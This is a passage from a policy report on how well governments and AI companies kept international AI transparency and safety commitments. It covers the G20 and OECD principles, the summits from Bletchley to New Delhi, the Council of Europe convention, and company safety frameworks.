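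The G20 ministers also treated the two halves of the text differently. They "support" the first section, which contains the principles for AI actors, but only "take note" of the second, which contains recommendations to governments. "Take note" is one of the weakest phrases in diplomacy, so the ministers backed their own duties less firmly than the principles, which fall mostly on others. The second section also has the only clause on checking, which encourages governments to gather evidence on how well they are implementing the principles. At their Osaka summit later that month, the G20 leaders "welcomed" the principles and described them as non-binding.

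By adopting the OECD's text, the G20 extended it to China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the OECD. Sources differ on how many adherents the text has through the OECD itself. ITU counts 47 governments, including 38 OECD members, while Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts the 38 members, ten other countries and the EU.

The OECD revised its principles in 2024 and added "capabilities and limitations" to what people should be able to learn about an AI system, but the G20's annex still has the 2019 wording. G20 leaders reaffirmed their AI principles in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). The United States boycotted that summit, and IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) adds that Argentina had reservations about the declaration. In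 six years the G20 had not set up a regular system for reporting how far its members followed the AI principles.

The OECD does more to follow up. Its policy observatory has documented over 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding, according to Hoxtell. Legislators can use the collection to find policies to copy. But it records only what governments have written down, so a country can add strategies to it without any developer disclosing more.

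### Four summits, from safety to impact

Britain started a series of international AI summits in November 2023, and each host has produced a text for governments to endorse. The table compares the four texts.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Wording on transparency | A promise with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on plans to deal with harmful capabilities | Another summit in 2024 |
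| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Promote accountability and transparency throughout the AI lifecycle" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | "Transparent" is one of seven adjectives for the AI that signatories want | None on frontier models |
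| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the US and China | None | None on frontier models |

The Bletchley Declaration was the first text in which the United States and China jointly recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is also the most specific of the four about disclosure, because it refers to developers' plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. But the governments only "encourage" developers to be open about these plans, which a minister could do by giving a speech.

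In Seoul, ministers went further and agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. The British government, which co-hosted the summit, announced that the countries wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. This was the most precise promise about frontier models in the series, because it set out what governments would produce and by when. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds, and governments still have no shared ones. Companies also made safety pledges in Seoul, some with deadlines.

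France widened the agenda of its February 2025 summit to include AI in the public interest, jobs and energy use. The summit's statement is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026, which has far more detail on what developers should disclose. Britain and the United States refused to sign the 2025 statement for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

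By the New Delhi summit, little about frontier models remained in the declaration. The words "safety" and "transparency" do not appear in the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. "Voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories "take note" of something six times. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. India had planned an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but it became the "Trusted AI Commons" before the declaration came out. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* lists the new name among the signs of disagreement over the direction of AI governance.

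The list of signatories kept growing after publication. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and the ministry's list now has 90 countries. MeriTalk notes that the United States signed alongside China, Iran and Russia. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the US signature suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global bodies. Seven months later, the United States got the whole G20 to back the Carolina Principles, which fits that reading.

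The number of countries signing roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the wording on developers disappeared. The vaguer text may not be why more countries signed. Bletchley was a small meeting by design and New Delhi a very large one, so the lists would have grown even with the same text. The United States also changed government in January 2025, and many of the countries that joined later cared more about getting AI than about restraining it.

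Those countries got something they wanted. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that the declaration deals with affordable access, skills and computing resources, and that companies promised alongside it to work on evaluations in under-represented languages. The testing institutes' joint exercises had shown that such evaluations also matter for safety.

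Critics doubt that these initiatives will lead to much. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* says that charters, coalitions and platforms are multiplying and may duplicate one another, and that follow-through from earlier summits has been weak. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) credits the declaration with a bold start but finds "gaping silences" in it. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, report complaints that companies had too much influence and that organisers physically excluded civil society. They add that campaigners want the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to correct this.

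The move away from safety has since partly reversed. In November 2026 Macron, who had hosted the broad 2025 summit, presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The July attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed probably changed the agenda more than anything governments had written at the summits.

### What the UN General Assembly resolved

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages states to promote "transparency, predictability, reliability and understandability" in AI systems that make or support decisions affecting users. Like the OECD's clause, this provision is aimed at users facing a decision. The resolution does not cover military AI, which the Assembly took up separately from December 2024, and it creates no procedure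 for checking whether states act on it.

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, also by consensus, a resolution drafted by China on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Within four months, each of the two leading AI powers had won the whole membership's support for a resolution of its own, without having to accept a duty to open its developers to outsiders.

The Assembly's later work was more practical. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue, and they created both by resolution in August 2025. The panel has since started to publish, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the first Dialogue, which brought governments, companies, academics and civil society to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Anyone could check whether governments had kept this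 promise by seeing whether the panel existed.

American support did not last. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States spoke out at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. Five months later, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. It had sponsored the first resolution but was by then the main opponent of the institutions. Any text that depends on a government's continued goodwill carries this risk.

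### The treaty that isn't in force

The only treaty in this group is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Article 8 requires parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The World's First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* explains that parties would have to adopt laws or administrative measures to carry out the convention.

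The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories and one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three.

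Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country signed separately, because the EU signed for all 27, so the three ratifications required from member states will probably have to come from those fifteen. Once enough signatories have ratified, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories had ratified on 1 December 2026, it would have taken effect in April 2027 at the earliest.

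Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to constrain frontier developers. The negotiators exempted national security and let each party either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty database, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act.

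Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, traces this outcome to disagreements between the United States and the EU. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted flexibility in how the treaty applied to companies, since Congress had not settled its own approach. It also wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to make it harder for countries such as China to join. The EU could not agree, because its member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. Each side therefore removed something the other had wanted to regulate. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that understanding the treaty's treatment of public and private actors requires knowing how it was negotiated.

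The convention's one ratification is weak evidence of changed conduct, because EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. Joining could change conduct more in the United States, but Hoxtell considers American ratification "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration. In November 2025 he still thought the convention would get the five ratifications it needs, but a year later it had only one.

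Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can claim to support human rights in AI without changing its laws. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does oblige signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it, but it is hard to name an AI policy that would clearly do that.

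Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification requires parliamentary votes, legal reviews and sometimes new laws, which take longer than signing. It would also start the work of a Conference of the Parties, in which governments would interpret the convention and monitor one another. The conference could not impose fines, but governments may still hesitate to create a body that could develop expectations they had not foreseen.

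### What governments delivered

The table sets the main promises and aims against the position in early December 2026.

| Promise or aim | Where governments made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A joint scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley summit | Delivered: interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Cooperation between safety institutes | Seoul summit | Delivered: a network that has published three joint testing exercises |
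| A scientific panel and a global dialogue | UN, Global Digital Compact | Delivered |
| A common definition of an AI system | OECD | Delivered: EU and Californian law use close versions |
| Shared thresholds for severe risk | Seoul summit | Not delivered |
| More openness from frontier developers | Bletchley summit | No clear improvement by late 2025; some companies disclosed less |
| Binding rules on AI and human rights | Council of Europe | Signed but not in force |

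Governments delivered what they could produce themselves, mostly reports, institutes and meetings. They did poorly where success depended on developers doing things they were reluctant to do, or on governments accepting binding commitments.

The International AI Safety Report is the best result of the summits. Governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. ITU notes that experts from 33 countries contributed to the 2025 edition. The report reviews the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards but does not recommend particular policies, which probably helped it survive changes of government and of summit theme. A small country's ministry can use it to check a company's claims against the published research, but not to see a developer's unpublished tests, because the experts who write the report have no power to demand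 them.

Versions of the OECD's non-binding definition of AI have ended up in binding law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques. Legislators replaced the list before the Act passed in 2024 with a definition close to the OECD's: a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The Council of Europe's negotiators used nearly the same words, and California's legislators used a version in SB 53. A developer that sells in Europe and California therefore does not have to argue about whether its product counts as AI in one place but not the other.

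Governments share a definition of an AI system but not of a frontier model or a serious incident, and those two definitions matter more for disclosure. The EU's and California's compute thresholds still differ by a factor of ten. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul could have narrowed that gap.

### How the G20 Research Group scores promises

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tried to measure systematically whether governments keep their summit promises. The G20 Research Group (2025) uses a method that its sister group on the G7 has applied since 1996. Analysts choose some of the commitments in a declaration and look for public evidence of what each member did afterwards. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The mean across all members becomes a percentage as follows:

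percentage = (mean + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

At their 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the G20 leaders emphasised the need for online platforms, such as TikTok and X, to be transparent and responsible, and promised to "work with platforms and relevant stakeholders". In *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) record scores of +1 for 13 members, 0 for seven and −1 for one, Mexico. The average is 0.57 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to 79% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

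Thirteen of the 21 members, or 62%, complied fully. The score is higher, at 79%, because the conversion gives half marks for a 0 (partial compliance). A summit where every member complied only partially would score 50%. A single member that moves from 0 to +1 raises the result by about 2.4 percentage points.

For a +1, the analysts required a member to take strong action in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders, such as helping to reach a consensus on safeguards. They did not require any platform to publish anything. A government could therefore score +1 while the platforms in its country became less open, and a government that passed a strict disclosure law without holding these meetings might score lower. The analysts had little choice but to use a vague test, because the leaders had promised only to "work with" platforms.

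The evidence can also be loosely related to the promise. Argentina got its score of 0 partly for an assembly of its federal transparency council, which reviewed the protection of personal data, and for an agreement with Ecuador on the same subject. The assembly met on 27 November 2024, eight days after the Rio summit ended. Representatives of 17 Argentine jurisdictions attended, so it was probably scheduled before the leaders had agreed on a declaration.

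As worded, the scoring rules overlap. A member that took strong action with platforms but not with other stakeholders fits the descriptions of both a 0 and a −1. The analysts presumably settled such cases sensibly, but others might have scored some members differently.

The G20 Research Group found average compliance of 70% across the 13 Rio commitments it assessed, up from 64% in its interim report. Compliance with the promise on platforms was therefore above average. None of the 13 dealt specifically with AI. Leaders made 174 commitments in Rio, and the group assesses those it considers priorities, so the average is weak evidence of compliance with the other 161.

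In the G7, by contrast, compliance with digital commitments averaged 74%, against 78% for all subjects, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit that draws on the G7 Research Group's assessments. The 74% average covers 22 commitments, and compliance with the six related ones from 2025 had reached 83% by December of that year. So digital commitments are not consistently easier or harder to keep than others, at least as these groups measure them. The differences are small enough that the choice of commitments could explain them.

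The scores are most useful for comparing members on the same promise or finding out what a government did after a summit. The G20 Research Group notes that South Africa's review of the first full cycle of G20 presidencies found a recent decline in performance, and compliance data is one of the few ways to test such an impression. But the scores measure effort, so a negotiator who cites "79% compliance" as proof that the G20 made platforms more transparent is misusing them.

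### Influence or coincidence

Political scientists disagreed about the value of compliance figures long before any existed for AI. In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore mean that an agreement requires little. For that reason, the Carolina Principles will probably score very well on compliance.

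It is hard to tell whether a commitment changes what governments do, as a dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows. Members of the Fund can accept a duty not to restrict certain payments abroad. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted this duty restricted payments less than others. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference arose because governments that already had the policies and conditions for open payments were more likely to accept the duty. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had accepted it with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. Both sides agreed that a simple comparison of the two groups cannot show the duty's effect, since the groups were different to begin with.

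Even a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories is often impossible for AI declarations, because hardly any countries are left to compare when 90 sign a text or the General Assembly adopts one without a vote. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement of 2025, but both have advanced developers and large testing institutes, so any later difference between them and, say, Portugal would have many possible causes.

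Copied wording is better evidence of influence. EU legislators replaced their own definition of AI with one close to the OECD's, which is hard to explain by coincidence. But the influence ran both ways, because the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and European officials took part in the revision. The origin of the Act's transparency duties is much harder to establish, because an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with a transparency requirement in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles.

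Looking at what governments were doing before they signed also helps show whether a declaration influenced them. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, but the institute grew out of a taskforce on the same subject that the government had announced in April 2023. The summit set the institute's launch date and may have brought it more money and prestige. South Korea is a better case for influence. Its government announced plans for an institute while hosting the 2024 summit and opened it six months later, in November. But a host has unusually strong reasons to have something to announce, so the Korean example is better evidence for the effect of hosting a summit than for the effect of signing its declaration.

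## What became of commitments made by companies

Governments could set up institutes and commission reports themselves, but only developers could test unreleased models and publish the results. International work on frontier AI has therefore relied heavily on promises from companies. A summit host can obtain these promises without a legislature's approval, including from firms based in other countries. According to Brookings, the underlying problem is that communities and countries feel the effects of AI locally, while the companies responsible operate beyond any single jurisdiction.

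Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. The institute had no legal power to demand it.

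### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first large set of company promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labelling AI-generated images and sound, reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect, but the White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept them.

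Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

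The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16, or about 21%. The scores may be low partly because companies sensibly keep some security details secret. But for each indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably publish more without helping thieves.

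Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Eight of the 16 companies had no image or audio models and got full marks because the commitment didn't apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to score with confidence. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although it encrypts users' messages in a way that also hides the sexual abuse of children.

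The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more precise. Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to them at the Seoul summit, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight duties:

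1. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduces it, and monitor how close a model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the company will "not develop or deploy" the model at all.
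5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out these duties, and share more detail with trusted actors.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The signatories added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but did not specify who should be able to do so. They also allowed themselves to change their approach, provided they published the change and their reasons. Only the publication of the framework had a deadline.

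### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. The table combines two lists by the evaluation organisation METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework by the Paris summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon; xAI, as a draft |
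| Framework, apparently late | NVIDIA |
| A related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance); Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

Eleven of the 20 therefore met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. This count is generous, because a company could publish a document that omitted half of the duties and still be included. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded a week after the summit that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, and named Meta, xAI and Mistral.

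Still, the deadline seems to have worked. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, and four other companies followed before 2025. The remaining six frameworks all appeared in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. All six companies are unlikely to have chosen those dates by chance, though some might have published a framework eventually anyway. Few of the government declarations left such clear evidence of influence.

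Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a framework in June 2026, two years after signing the Seoul commitments. Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so EU officials may have a framework from it that the public can't read, but that would not fulfil its Seoul promise to publish one.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks shows how far they follow the Seoul text. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. All except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's have capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, have conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, though their Seoul promise covered both.

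METR recorded whether a framework had each element, which is an easy test to pass. A missing capability threshold doesn't prove a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on other factors, such as estimated risk. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they are worth having.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, used a much stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

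The scores are low partly because of the standard, which one of the researchers had helped develop and which comes from industries with decades of experience. The 51% is more informative because reaching it doesn't require inventing anything new. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, has a risk committee of senior managers and promises yearly external audits, and most American developers could copy both. But a company further from the frontier may find such commitments easier to make, since it is less likely to have to delay a valuable product.

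The wording is weakest where a decision would cost money. Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and executives usually make the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable", outsiders cannot show that releasing a model broke the promise.

### How the promises changed

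Two companies weakened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but changed this to "may notify".

Google DeepMind defined one of its thresholds as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. In the next version of its framework, it removed the number and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Earlier, OpenAI had dropped a team effort to find new categories of risk, which was in its first framework but is not in the current one.

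Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to publish reasons. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text. A change log would help outsiders tell whether a simpler text reflects weaker practice.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also considered some of the strongest safeguards out of reach for a single company. It kept the possibility of a delay if it has a significant lead, and promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

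The argument about competitors is reasonable, because a pause by one company does little if three others are a few months behind. But this was also true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. An earlier version of the promise had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Under the new version, Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is large enough to justify a delay.

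The fourth Seoul duty makes no exception for what competitors do, so a signatory goes against the main text if it develops a model whose risks exceed its thresholds because a rival would do so anyway. It can still cite the sentence that lets companies change their approach if they give reasons. That sentence was probably meant to cover improvements in the science of testing, but it isn't limited to them.

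In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The companies' calls in June 2026 for a possible slowdown do not replace these promises. No company offered to stop first, and the Institute points out that the slowdown would require several companies in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms.

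### The Gemini 2.5 Pro complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that the public could use. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, feared that other companies would also start to treat safety reports as optional.

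Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously check its models. It told TIME magazine that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it in March.

The parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the promise, but its wording gave Google a defence. The Seoul signatories promised to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations without saying when, and to consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate". Requiring the report "by the day of release" would have settled the dispute.

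### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In October 2023, the G7's Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include managing risks, publishing transparency reports and protecting data. Companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House commitments, so at first nobody could tell who was following it.

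In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to fill this gap. Companies that take part complete a long questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The questions cover seven areas:

- how the company identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects its information;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it organises governance and handles incidents;
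- how it marks AI-generated content;
- what research on safety it does or pays for;
- what it does for wider human and global interests.

The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, drew on reports from 20 organisations. Many had people attack their systems to test them, and some used AI to help with the testing. Large technology firms had more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society. Few other organisations used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content. A small company can use these findings to learn what its peers do, but they provide little evidence of whether a specific frontier model is safe.

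Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not either, and their government did not help write the code.

The Future of Life Institute praises the framework as the first worldwide standard for disclosing safety practices "in comparable detail", but the answers can be hard to compare. Companies all receive the same questions and answer in their own words. If one company writes that it tests models "before every major release" and another that it tests "continuously", a reader can't tell which tests more, because neither has defined its terms or given a number. The respondents also range from frontier developers to firms that build products on other companies' models, so the same question can refer to very different work. The OECD does not check whether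 the answers are true.

### How companies compare in the latest index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute collected up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades alongside the companies' record on three voluntary texts.

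| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Hiroshima report | EU Code of Practice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Published | No | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | No | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | No | No public position | D− |
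| xAI | Signed | Published | No | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | None | No | Signed | F |

The three companies that took part in all of these agreements have the best grades, partly because participation counts towards the grade. xAI published a framework but still failed, because the reviewers found nothing in it that ties a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Z.ai has no framework but ranks above xAI, largely because of the Chinese regulations it has to follow.

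Two of the index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether its staff endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, so the index is not a measure of kept promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A reader who considers those concerns exaggerated has reason to give the grades less weight than the facts about what each company published.

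Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, to which businesses can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair objection to the grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Mistral was already releasing open-weight models when it promised one.

### What outsiders can't see

Researchers can establish whether a document exists but can rarely tell whether a company follows it. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, and the institute reported the claim without being able to verify it.

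Promises to share information privately are even harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members would tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had "successfully shared" such information. It did not name the companies or the kinds of incident, and readers cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged or how urgent they were.

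The absence of a written policy or public evidence can also be misleading. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, but California's SB 53 already required it to report some of them. In the White House study, a score of zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under their commitment on public reporting.

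### New Delhi and the White House accord

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies including Indian developers also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings, and to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills.

Neither promise had a public deadline, and by early December 2026 no joint results were publicly known. Published usage statistics would be weak evidence that the promises had an effect, because Anthropic had begun publishing such figures in February 2025, a year before the promises were made in New Delhi.

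Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. AP reported that the companies would "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but it is unclear whether the force will check what the companies do.

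The most visible results so far are OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators, though Sam Altman had promised to give evaluators access before the companies signed the accord. No auditor's report under the accord was publicly known by early December, but two months is a short time for an audit. The first real test will be whether the companies publish the auditors' findings.

### For and against relying on pledges

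Speed is the strongest argument for pledges. Nine months after the Seoul summit, 11 companies had a written procedure for severe risks. Pledges also reach companies that resist other rules. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but published a framework for the Paris deadline. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods under a voluntary agreement before a government writes one into law.

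Both the EU's Code and SB 53 now call for safety frameworks, and those written between 2023 and 2025 gave lawmakers examples to build on. Publicity may also have some effect on its own. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in saying so.

Critics answer that companies benefit from a promise as soon as they make it and face few consequences if they break it. A pledge can also persuade the public and legislators that someone has dealt with a problem when nothing has changed. Competition then weakens the promises. If Google may take account of risks that rivals already create, and Meta sets its threshold at what its model would "uniquely" make possible, a careless release by one company loosens the limits on both. The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds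 would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both sides are describing the same weakness, which is that a company's promise can't bind its competitors.

Writing companies' commitments into law has solved less than it seems to. Under SB 53, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A firm promise therefore carries a legal risk that "may consider" does not, which gives a company's lawyers reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Companies can also keep their voluntary promises apart from those they make to comply with the law. Anthropic describes how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53. A broken promise in a voluntary policy of this kind would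 be an especially difficult case.

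## Writing principles that can be checked and enforced

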